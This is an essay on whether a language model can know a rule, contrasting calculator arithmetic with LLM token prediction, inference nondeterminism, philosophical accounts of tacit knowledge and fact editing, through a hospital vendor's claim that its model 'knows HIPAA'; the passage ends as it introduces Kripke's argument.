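# Whether a Language Model Can Know a Rule, and What the Comparison with Calculators Shows about Reliability

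## What a calculator and a language model each do

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT and similar products run on language models that have been trained further to give more useful answers. People often explain these systems by saying that a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic, while a language model only predicts words. The contrast matters when someone sells a model for work governed by rules. Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its model "knows HIPAA" the way a calculator knows addition. Before the hospital can decide whether to believe this, it has to work out what the claim means.

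The United States Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996. In everyday use, "HIPAA" mostly refers to the privacy regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services issued under the Act. They apply to health plans, most hospitals and doctors, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the contractors that handle patient records for any of these. The regulations limit when these organisations may use or disclose information that identifies a patient, and they give patients rights over their own records. An organisation that breaks the regulations can face civil penalties. Some provisions only require counting days or checking a list, but others require judgement, which addition does not.

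The comparison is easier to assess after following one small sum, 68 + 57, through both kinds of machine.

### 68 + 57 in a calculator

Many calculators store each decimal digit of a number as four bits (zeros and ones). *Reverse-engineering an early calculator chip with four-phase logic* describes this scheme in the Sharp EL-8, where one chip turns each digit key into a 4-bit code and a separate chip does the arithmetic. In the usual code, 6 is 0110, 8 is 1000, 5 is 0101 and 7 is 0111.

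The adding circuit consists of small units called full adders. A full adder has three input wires, each at 0 or 1. Two hold the bits from the two numbers being added, and the third holds the carry from the position to the right. It also has two output wires. The sum wire goes to 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry wire goes to 1 when at least two are. Three inputs allow eight combinations, and the wiring fixes the output for each.

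The calculator starts with the units. Adding 8 and 7 gives 1000 + 0111 = 1111, which is 15 in binary. A decimal digit can't exceed 9, so whenever a column's sum does, the circuit adds 6. (Four bits allow sixteen patterns, and decimal digits use only ten of them; adding 6 skips the six unused ones.) That gives 10101. The last four bits, 0101, are the digit 5, and the 1 in front is the carry. In the tens column, the circuit adds 6, 5 and the carry to get 1100, or 12. This is also more than 9, so the circuit adds 6 again to get 10010, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column contains only that carry, so the display shows 125.

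Nothing in this depends on the particular numbers. In every column the circuit takes two digits a and b and an incoming carry c, and it produces a digit d and an outgoing carry c′ such that

a + b + c = 10c′ + d

A carry of one into the next column equals ten in the column it came from, so carrying preserves the total. Each column takes two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which gives only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs. Someone who checks those 200 cases, and checks that the columns connect properly, has covered every sum that fits on the display. On an eight-digit machine, that is about 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers, too many to try one by one.

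A calculator follows the rule of addition in the sense that engineers wrote the rule into the machine in a form that the machine executes and an inspector can read. The rest of the discussion calls this an *explicit rule*. Reading such a rule can be hard work, but people do it. The Sinclair Scientific, a calculator from 1974, kept its program in a 3,520-bit memory on the chip. IEEE Spectrum's *This Classic Calculator Was Literally Reverse Engineered From the Bare Metal* recounts that its methods remained unknown for decades. Then Ken Shirriff, who takes old chips apart to see how they work, recovered the exact algorithms and built a simulator that runs the original code, which he presents in *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack*.

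### The same sum in a language model

Now give the text "68 + 57 =" to a language model that has no calculator attached. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network then carries out a long series of multiplications and additions, using the billions of numerical weights that training has settled. At the end it has a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

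pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that only three tokens have scores high enough to matter:

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 10 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 73.6% |
| 115 | 7 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| 126 | 6 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

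One way to turn these probabilities into an answer is to draw a token at random, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice controlled by the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the leading token, and a high one spreads them out. In the example, the same network with the same scores gets the sum wrong about one time in sixteen at T = 1 and more than one time in four at T = 2. The other method always takes the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding, and by convention "temperature zero" means the same thing, since the formula cannot divide by zero.

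The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Some models treat 125 as a single token, and others write numbers digit by digit. An adder begins with the units because the carries start there. A model that writes digit by digit has to produce the leading 1 first, which is the carry out of the tens column, before it has written the tens digit. It therefore does not reach the right answer by carrying out the schoolbook procedure in the visible text.

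This description leaves open how the network gives 125 the highest score. The network might have memorized this particular sum, it might combine a rough estimate of the size with a guess at the last digit, or it might actually add. Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" describes the form of its output but not the method that produces it. For example, one could connect an ordinary adder to a program that assigns probability 1 to the correct token and 0 to all others. The resulting system would predict the next token and also follow the rule of addition. The popular contrast is therefore too hasty, because it compares a calculator's internal method with the form of a language model's output.

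### What "deterministic" runs together

People use "deterministic" for at least three properties, so the more careful claim that calculators are deterministic and language models are not is ambiguous. A system can be *repeatable*, giving the same output whenever the input is the same. It can be *correct*. It can also produce its output by an explicit rule for the task. People probably confuse these properties because a good calculator has all three, but other systems have almost any combination of them.

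If a printed table of the sums of all two-digit numbers misprints 68 + 57 as 115, anyone who looks up that sum will get the same wrong answer every time. An answer can therefore be repeatable without being correct. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* relies on this distinction when it tests language models. Its questions are multiple-choice, so it is easy to check whether a model gave the same letter again and, separately, whether the letter was right.

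Computers rely on the Miller–Rabin primality test even though it isn't repeatable in any useful sense. It tests whether a large odd number n is prime. It halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d, counts the halvings as s, and picks a random base a between 2 and n − 2. It then computes the remainder of aᵈ on division by n and squares that remainder up to s − 1 times, reducing by n after each squaring. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. A number that breaks this pattern is certainly composite, but one that fits it may be either prime or a composite that happens to fit for that base.

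The test can give different answers for 91 on different runs, depending on which base it happens to pick. The number is composite, since 91 = 7 × 13. Here n − 1 = 90 = 2 × 45, so s is 1 and only the first remainder counts. With base 3, the remainder of 3⁴⁵ is 27, and the test correctly reports that 91 is composite. With base 10, the remainder is 90, and 91 passes as "probably prime". Of the 88 bases that the procedure may pick, 16 give this false pass.

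Mathematicians have proved, however, that for any odd composite number at most a quarter of the bases give a false pass. Twenty independent draws therefore let a composite number through with a probability of at most 4⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion, and this holds even if an adversary picked the number. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, say the test falls short of proper mathematical proof because it doesn't give certainty. They also record the reply that such a test can be less likely to mislead than an ordinary long proof is to contain a mistake. Miller–Rabin is trustworthy because its rule is open to inspection and mathematicians could prove a bound on its errors, and its randomness reduces its reliability very little.

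A language model under greedy decoding is close to the reverse. It is repeatable in principle, because it involves no random draw, but nobody wrote a rule for addition into it. The explicit instructions it executes are formulas and the rule "take the highest score", which anyone with access can read. These instructions are the same whether the question is about addition, cookery or patient records. Nobody can read a rule for addition off the weights in the way that Shirriff read the Sinclair's program. Whether a rule might be present in some less direct way depends on what one takes knowing a rule to require. Greedy decoding also does not guarantee correct answers. If training had left 115 with the top score, the model would give 115 every time, like the misprinted table.

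Repeatability also depends on how someone runs a system. A computer's random draws normally come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed removes the randomness of sampling. Fixing the seed also makes Miller–Rabin give the same verdict each time, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer in either case.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

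The language models that companies serve can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. Horace He explained why in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Tanswell and Berg assume in a footnote that the output will be the same, as do most people who have thought about the matter.

His main demonstration used Qwen3-235B, a large open model. He gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the answers varied here without being wrong.

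The underlying cause is rounding. Computers usually store a neural network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of these additions for each token.

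A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software picks its order of addition partly according to the size of the batch. When traffic changes the batch size, the rounding changes and the model's scores shift very slightly. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the part of the usual explanation that blames the graphics processors (GPUs) running the models, which holds that their many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so the additions happen in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU, gave results that matched to the last bit. Given the full set of requests, the server always does the same thing, but a single user neither sees nor controls the other requests, so the service is not repeatable for that user.

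The remedy is to rewrite the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a test that generated 1,000 short texts with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version 55, and an improved version 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for serving models, now includes the same approach, so customers who want repeatability can ask for it.

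*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often this happens in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. It compared 32,640 next-token choices when the text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The batch changed 62 of them (0.19%), all near-ties in which the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. In the invented table above, 125 leads by 3, so rounding of this size would never change the choice. But long answers contain many choices, and one changed token can change all the text after it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

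They also found that, for one model, the batch affected more than half of the decision steps at most text lengths but none at 512 tokens, because of how the software happens to divide up the work. A hospital that checked repeatability with a quick trial at that length would conclude that the problem did not exist.

Their attempted fix shows that a model can become more repeatable without becoming more accurate. They trained small models further to widen the leading token's lead, which makes near-ties rarer. The share of answers that differed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, by between 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points. The standard part of the training pushes a model towards the correct token, while the added part widens the lead of whichever token is already in front, correct or not. The loss of accuracy might not carry over to large models, but the added part would work the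 same way in them.

The same holds for the software remedy. If a model's highest-scoring answer to a question about disclosing a patient's record is wrong, a perfectly repeatable service gives the hospital that wrong answer every time. Repeatability does let an auditor rerun the case and see what happened. But it guarantees the same answer only for identical inputs, and patient records and staff questions rarely recur word for word. The 200 column checks on the adder cover both 68 + 57 and 57 + 68, while a repeatable model that gets the first sum right may still get the second wrong.

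### How calculators go wrong

Calculators also make mistakes, as the history of computing shows, but the belief that they don't is very common. For example, Eldin Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University, writes in Public Accountant's *Actually, AI is a 'word calculator'* (2025) that calculators, unlike chatbots, "don't make mistakes".

The best-known counterexample is the Pentium division bug, which made early versions of Intel's Pentium processor return slightly wrong results when dividing certain pairs of numbers. Tanswell and Berg report that the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault through errors in the output of code he had written to generate sets of primes. Intel traced it to a few missing entries in a table that the division circuit used, so the chip was a small, real case of the misprinted table.

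Other calculators err while working just as their makers intended. A machine that keeps about sixteen digits, for example, loses the 0.1 when it computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰. Tanswell and Berg add that in 2025 Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 − 999,999,999,999,998, which they attribute to floating-point arithmetic. Google's program probably did some extra rounding as well, because the standard 64-bit format holds both numbers exactly. The Sinclair Scientific gave worse answers, even though it followed an explicit rule. To sell it for $120 against a rival at $395, its designers squeezed the program into 320 words of memory, and Hackaday's *Ken Shirriff Completely Reverse Engineers the 1974 Sinclair Scientific Calculator* (2013) calls the result "slow and inaccurate".

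Both machines make errors, but they differ in what people can do about an error once they have found it. People can trace a calculator's error to its source. The missing entries determine which divisions go wrong on a faulty Pentium, and a chip with the entries restored gets all of those divisions right. A programmer who knows how many digits a format keeps can work out in advance how large the rounding error in a given calculation can become. Anyone with the Sinclair's code can run the simulator on any input and compare the result with the true value.

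Suppose instead that a language model gives 115 as the answer to 68 + 57. Its developers have no entry to correct. They can train the model further on that sum, but then they must test it again to learn whether 69 + 57 has also improved and whether something unrelated has become worse. Researchers have made some progress in tracing how particular models handle arithmetic, but nobody can yet do for a whole commercial model what Shirriff did for the Sinclair.

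A calculator's explicit rule makes inspection possible, but this advantage is limited because someone still has to inspect it. Intel's engineers could read the Pentium's table, yet Intel still sold the faulty chips. Nicely found the problem by noticing strange outputs, which is how people find most faults in language models.

### The "calculator for words"

Vendors could point to a more favourable comparison between language models and calculators, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, Willison (2023) argued against using a chatbot as a search engine. He wrote that a model cannot store every fact in its training text and will produce a convincing answer whether or not it has the fact. He recommended using it on text that the user supplies, to summarise an essay, extract facts from an article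 or reword a paragraph. He warned that a model can make things up even then, having caught Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard adding made-up details to material that they should have taken entirely from search results. Willison used "calculator for words" to advise readers which jobs to give a model, and did not claim that a model is as accurate as a calculator.

Andy Baio objected that language models, unlike calculators, don't give the same answer every time. Willison agreed and added the point to his post as a flaw in the analogy. It now looks like the weaker of the two objections in the post. Willison (2025) found Thinking Machines' explanation of the variation convincing. According to that explanation, the answers vary because of how companies run their models, which companies can change if they accept slower service.

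Public Accountant's article defends the label on other grounds. Milak argues that generative AI does calculate, because it works out which words tend to go together, much as English speakers have absorbed that tea is "strong" and never "powerful". He is right, but a weather forecast is also a calculation, so his argument doesn't help the hospital. A buyer needs to know whether the machine calculates what they need. A model can calculate the probability of every word in a sentence about patient privacy without any arithmetic errors, and the sentence can still misstate the law.

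Only Anthony Bucci's objection, which Willison added to his post in December 2023, still holds. Bucci wrote that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses, a well-defined interface and well-understood behaviour, while a chatbot's uses are open-ended and unspecified. No change to the server software would fix this. A calculator's keypad accepts only numbers and operations, and everyone agrees in advance on the right answer to each calculation. A vendor who announces that a model "knows HIPAA" has not yet said which questions the model is meant to answer, or who decides what the right answers are.

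## Deciding what knowing a rule requires

Even if the vendor lists the questions that its model is meant to answer, and the hospital's lawyers settle the right answers, the word "knows" is still ambiguous. The vendor may mean only that the model's answers match the regulations. This is *conformity*, and it doesn't depend on what produces the answers. At the other extreme, the vendor may mean that the model contains the regulations as explicit rules and executes them, as the Sinclair Scientific executed its program. But nobody wrote such rules into a language model's weights. If the vendor is claiming more than conformity, it needs a meaning of "knows" between these two.

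Philosophers were trying to decide what knowing a rule requires long before language models existed, because the same problem arises with people. Most English speakers form correct sentences but cannot state the rules of English grammar.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers know these rules tacitly, and that this knowledge explains how they speak. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1970, distinguishing fitting a rule from being guided by one. Behaviour *fits* a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly. A rule *guides* behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. A falling stone merely fits the law of falling bodies, while a beginner who forms a Latin verb by reciting the endings is guided by a rule.

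Chomsky needed rules that guide people who cannot state them. But as Céline Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, many different sets of rules describe the same behaviour equally well. If a speaker represents none of them explicitly, it is hard to see what makes one set guide the speaker while the others only describe what the speaker does.

The same difficulty arises for simple machines. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block compares two multipliers that take decimal numbers and always give the same decimal answers. One converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Block also describes a program that multiplies m by n through repeated addition. It starts with an answer of 0 and adds m to it n times. Nobody could tell from a list of correct products which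 of these methods had produced it.

Budding gives an example with a neural network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog", and they might equally fit a rule about slitted and round pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate these two rules. But the surviving rule would still only describe the network's answers, without explaining why the network gives them. (Saul Kripke sharpened the problem with "quus", an invented function that agrees with addition for small numbers.)

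### A hundred sums, stored or worked out

In a 1990 paper about neural networks, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed answering Quine by looking for the difference inside the system. Two machines that add single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, illustrate his idea.

One machine is a table with 100 cells, one for each pair of digits. When someone enters 7 + 8, it displays the contents of the cell for that pair. The other machine is an adder. It works out the total, and if this is 10 or more, a single carry circuit puts a 1 in the tens place. Both machines get every sum right, so both conform to the rule of addition.

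The lookup table and the adder give the same answers until they are damaged. If someone changes the table's cell for 7 + 8 to read 14, that sum goes wrong and the other 99 stay right, including 8 + 7, which has its own cell. If someone cuts the wire that takes the adder's carry to the tens place, 7 + 8 gives 5 and 9 + 9 gives 8. All 45 sums that need a carry are now wrong, and the other 55 are still right. This pattern of errors shows that all the carrying in the adder went through one part.

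A tester who tries five different sums picked at random will find the cut wire about 95% of the time, but the bad cell only 5% of the time. A fault in a shared part does more damage but is also much easier to find. The Pentium's missing table entries fall between these cases. The chip used its table repeatedly during each division, so a few missing entries could spoil many different divisions.

The philosopher Gareth Evans had already made a similar argument about language. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence separately, and another might have learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both could understand the same sentences. But if the speaker who had learned the words forgot a name, they would lose ten sentences at once, and if they learned a new name, they would gain ten.

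Davies called the middle grade *tacit knowledge* and set three conditions for it, which Budding explains. One is that the system's inputs and outputs must have a *semantic description*, meaning they stand for something. The adder's inputs stand for numbers, while a falling stone has no inputs that stand for anything. Budding thinks language models clearly meet this condition, because their inputs and outputs are words.

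The main condition is *causal systematicity*. A system meets it for a group of inputs and outputs that share a pattern, such as all the sums that carry, if it contains what Davies calls "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for the whole group. The adder has such a mechanism, unlike the table. The condition is always relative to a pattern, so asking whether a system is causally systematic makes sense only when someone has specified the rule.

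The remaining condition, *syntactic structure*, requires inputs that belong together to share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. The term does not refer to grammar here. In the adder, the digit 8 always puts the pattern 1000 on the input wires, and the circuit responds to that pattern in the same way every time.

The HIPAA regulations normally give a hospital 30 days to act on a patient's request for a copy of their records. Suppose a model states this deadline correctly in a letter to a patient, in a staff quiz and in reply to a question in Spanish. It conforms to the rule each time, but it has tacit knowledge of the rule only if a common mechanism produces all these answers, so that altering the mechanism would change all of them without changing other deadlines. If the model learned each answer from a different text, a developer who corrected the quiz answer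 after a change in the law might leave the old deadline in the letters.

Davies can therefore reply to Quine that two sets of rules can fit the same behaviour and still predict different results when someone interferes with the mechanism. This reply doesn't require the system to state its rules, or an inspector to read them off. Budding adds that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can depend on how hard people have to work to find the rule. If researchers learned to describe exactly how a network encodes a rule, its knowledge would have been tacit only in that sense.

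### A machine with the intelligence of a jukebox

Block used his best-known thought experiment to challenge the idea that good enough behaviour would settle the matter without any need to look inside. He was arguing against Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if a judge, exchanging typed messages with it, can't tell it from a person.

Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. A person can type only so many characters in that time, so there is a finite number of possible opening messages. Programmers list them all and write one sensible reply to each, imagining how Block's Aunt Bubbles would respond. Asked to explain general relativity, for example, she might refer the judge to her nephew, the professor. Under each reply, the programmers list everything the judge could type next and write one answer to each, continuing until this tree of messages and replies covers the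 full hour. The machine looks up each of the judge's messages in the tree and displays the stored reply. It would do as well as Aunt Bubbles in the test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a jukebox", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

Block knows that the machine is too big to exist. He needs it only to be possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. When judging a real system, size matters too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, while the largest language models have perhaps 10¹² or 10¹³ weights. A language model therefore cannot be a table with a cell for every possible question, so it must treat many different inputs alike.

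The model may still treat inputs differently when the same rule covers them. It may have memorized the answers to common questions and use a rough method for the rest. Single-digit sums appear so often in text that a model could easily memorize all 100, and the same may be true of popular questions about patient privacy. The comparison with Block's machine is therefore more useful when applied to one rule at a time than to a whole model.

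### Whether a neural network can qualify

Davies concluded that the neural networks of his time could not have tacit knowledge because, in his view, they failed the condition of syntactic structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a related argument in 1988, as part of a wider dispute about whether such networks could explain thought. They argued that classical computer models of the mind, unlike neural networks, use representations built from parts, as sentences are built from words. A calculator represents 8 with the same pattern wherever it occurs, but in the networks Davies considered, a word's pattern of activity varied with its surroundings. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee" therefore had no exact property in common, and without one, nothing ensures that the two inputs reach the same mechanism.

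In *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, Schröder (1998) objected that Davies's test puts these networks in the same class as lookup tables. That seems wrong, since a trained network can often respond sensibly to an input it has never received, whereas a table has no entry for such an input. Schröder proposed a different version of causal systematicity and also suggested that a tacit rule could be psychologically real without causing anything. But interfering with the mechanism can't reveal a rule that causes nothing, so this suggestion gives up the best reply to Quine.

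Budding keeps causal systematicity and weakens the condition of syntactic structure instead. Present language models are *transformers*, which first convert each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like coordinates. Training tends to give words with similar meanings similar coordinates. Budding argues that inputs with similar meanings can reach the same mechanism without sharing an identical property, as long as their coordinates are close.

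Budding may concede more to Davies than she needs to. In a standard transformer, the embedding layer gives a token the same coordinates wherever it occurs, apart from information about its position, and later layers mix in the context. So two prompts that both contain the token "coffee" do start with something in common. Budding needs the weaker condition for paraphrases, where the words differ but the meaning is the same.

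However, nearness is a poor guide for many rules. The sums 5 + 4 and 5 + 5 look similar, but only the second requires a carry. A reply to a patient meets the deadline on day 30 but misses it on day 31. For rules like these, a network must not only group similar inputs but also separate inputs that are almost the same. Budding's argument shows that transformers could have the shared mechanisms that Davies required. To find out whether they do, researchers have to interfere with a model, as someone might cut the wire in the adder.

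### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence comes from an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Early models such as GPT-J complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and Meng's team tried to find where the models store this association.

A transformer passes its lists of numbers through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each token separately. Using a method called causal tracing, Meng's team corrupted the model's internal activity until it stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. MLPs in the middle of the stack had the largest effect.

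The team thought these layers work like a memory with keys and values. The weights in part of an MLP form a matrix W. When the model has processed "Eiffel Tower", its activity there forms a key k, and the product Wk is the value the memory returns, which includes information about where the tower is. To move the tower to Rome, the team calculated a new value v* that would make the model answer "Rome". They then changed W so that Wk = v*, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

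They measured whether the edit carried over to other wordings (generalisation) and whether it left unrelated facts unchanged (specificity). Both scores were high, though neither was perfect. Budding reports that, in a version of the example that moves the tower to Berlin, the edited model generated text in which people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. She argues that we should expect this pattern from a causal common factor. If the model had memorized each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only the sentence it targeted.

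The two adding machines show a serious problem with this inference. Suppose someone disconnects the left-hand digit of the display. In the adder, the same 45 sums go wrong as when the carry wire is cut, although no carrying happens in the display. Those sums also go wrong in the table machine, because they are the ones with two-digit answers. An experimenter who saw only the errors would conclude that the lookup table had a carry circuit. A change that affects a whole group of answers shows that they all pass through the altered part, but that part may come after the machine has found the answer.

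The objection doesn't refute Meng's result, because the middle layers of a transformer are not its display. But later work made it less certain where a model stores a fact. In a 2023 study that Budding discusses, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places identified by causal tracing. Researchers can evidently change an answer by editing a place where the old one may not have been stored. Budding accepts that causal tracing may not reliably find the common factor, and suggests that a model may spread a fact over several layers. She also notes that one part of a network often takes part in several unrelated processes, so an edit may have side effects.

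Budding's doctoral thesis of November 2025, *What do language models know when they know language?*, sets out criteria for such interventions. It draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who explains causes in terms of what would change if someone intervened. Budding applies the criteria to two methods from the technical literature and concludes that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of them finds tacit knowledge. That seems right for some facts in some models, but a rule like addition needs a different kind of evidence. Budding counts a fact as a simple kind of rule because many wordings of a question call for the same answer, whereas addition calls for a different answer to almost every question. Changing where a model places the Eiffel Tower cannot show whether the model contains anything like a carry circuit, and researchers have looked for the circuits of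 addition directly.

### The case that there is nothing but statistics

Many people think this search rests on a mistake. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, makes one of the most careful versions of the objection. When someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan says the person is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistical distribution of words in public text. The underlying model does the same thing when it completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", even though a reader sees one answer as a historical fact and the other as a line from a nursery rhyme. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word usually follows "the country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

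Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors made a related argument in 2021, calling language models "stochastic parrots". On their account, a model stitches together pieces of language according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to text that somebody wrote to communicate. A year earlier, Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means.

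These arguments are strongest where the truth of an answer depends on something outside the text. Whether a hospital may send a record to an employer can depend on whether the patient signed a form, and a model cannot learn that from public text. Shanahan allows that a larger system that includes a language model can do better if it consults outside sources. A model connected to the hospital's records could at least check for the form.

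The arguments are weaker for rules that apply whatever the words refer to. Shanahan recognises this for logic. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and nobody needs to have encountered a squirgle to see this. Similarly, a model doesn't need access to 68 real objects to add 68 and 57 correctly, so having received only text does not show that it can't.

Shanahan's description of what people are "really asking" has the same gap as "only predicts the next token", since neither explains how a model finds its answers. To account for training on human ratings, he changes the question to which likely words would also please the raters. Developers now also reward models for correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The description can always be revised to cover the latest form of training, but that doesn't make it any more informative about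 the model's method.

Shanahan says that people can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by the rules of logic, because the causal structure of its computation mirrors the structure of valid inference. He says researchers would have to reverse-engineer a bare language model and find a mechanism that also mirrored valid inference before they could fully trust its reasoning. This requirement is nearly the same as Davies's causal systematicity. Shanahan and Budding disagree about when to use the word "know", but they would look for much the same thing inside the model.

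### What a training objective leaves open

In the main part of training, developers trained the model to predict the next token. It doesn't follow that predicting is all the model does, although the popular version of the sceptical argument concludes this.

Training of this kind scores the network by the probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. A network that has memorized its sums gets the same score as one that adds, if both produce the same probabilities. Like marking only the final answers on a test, this allows the network to learn to add but doesn't ensure that it will.

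Another of Budding's examples shows that a model can also fail to learn what its developers trained it to learn. Researchers found that an image classifier that was good at recognising horses relied on a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same source, so the scores had not revealed the problem. Similarly, a vendor who says "we trained the model on HIPAA" has described what the training was for. The model may have learned the regulations, or it may have learned that a mention of a patient's employer usually goes with the answer "no".

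Researchers first had this dispute in the 1980s, over the English past tense. Children often say "went" correctly, then say "goed" for a while before returning to "went". The usual explanation was that they had discovered the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a small network that converted the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. They trained it first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on 410 more. The network went through a similar phase of errors and handled many new verbs correctly. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a network could behave as though it followed a rule without containing that rule.

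Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long examination of what the network did. The network gave some new verbs bizarre past tenses, such as "membled" for "mail". It received only the sound of a verb, so it could not distinguish "ring", whose past tense is "rang", from "wring", whose past tense is "wrung". They also argued that its childlike errors came largely from the sudden jump from ten verbs to 420, and that children's vocabularies don't grow that way. Pinker and Prince concluded that the network had not captured the rule "add -ed", which applies to any regular verb, whatever it sounds like.

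Neither side could settle this by appealing to the training objective, because it was the same whichever side was right. Pinker and Prince argued from the network's errors and from an analysis of what its inputs could represent. This was strong evidence against that network, but it could not show that every network would fail. Anyone making the same case against a current language model would have to examine that model.

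### Belief, justification and the world

Some philosophers would not call any of this knowledge. On a traditional definition, a person knows something only if they believe it, it is true, and they have a good reason for believing it. Budding acknowledges that tacit knowledge may not meet this definition and leaves open whether it should count as knowledge. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France needs some idea of what a country and a capital are, but a speaker can tacitly know a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to express it. People can also use a belief for many purposes, but they use tacit knowledge of grammar for little besides speaking and understanding language.

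In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul take a more generous approach. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities and distinguish from the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have. How the two are related depends on how far a language model's abilities involve structured models of the world like those cognitive scientists attribute to people. Yildirim and Paul expect a system to recover as much of this structure as its tasks make worthwhile. If they are right, a language model whose training rewarded only routine privacy questions may lack the structure that an unusual one requires.

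A hospital would benefit from some of what these richer notions add. A clerk who knows the 30-day deadline in the full sense can say which regulation sets it, and will stop relying on it after learning that the law has changed. But the vendor compared its model to a calculator, which has no beliefs or reasons. If knowing required them, the calculator wouldn't know addition, and the comparison would fail regardless of what the model could do. Mere conformity is too easy a standard, since a printed list of a hundred questions and answers would meet it for those questions.

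The most useful reading of the vendor's claim is therefore Davies's middle grade, which means that for a given provision of HIPAA, the model has an internal mechanism that produces its answers wherever that provision applies. The vendor would have to support this separately for each provision, because systematicity is always relative to a pattern. It would also have to show that the mechanism embodies the right rule. A model that used a 60-day deadline consistently in every letter, quiz and reply could meet all of Davies's conditions even if the Department of Health and Human Services had never issued that rule.

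## What a record of correct answers can show

Vendors usually support a claim like "our model knows HIPAA" with test results. Suppose this vendor has asked its model 2,000 questions about patient privacy, and the hospital's lawyers agree every answer is correct. This shows that the model conforms to HIPAA on those 2,000 questions. But the hospital cares about the questions its staff will ask next year, so it has to assume the model will go on in the same way. An argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982 makes it surprisingly hard to say what "the same way" means.

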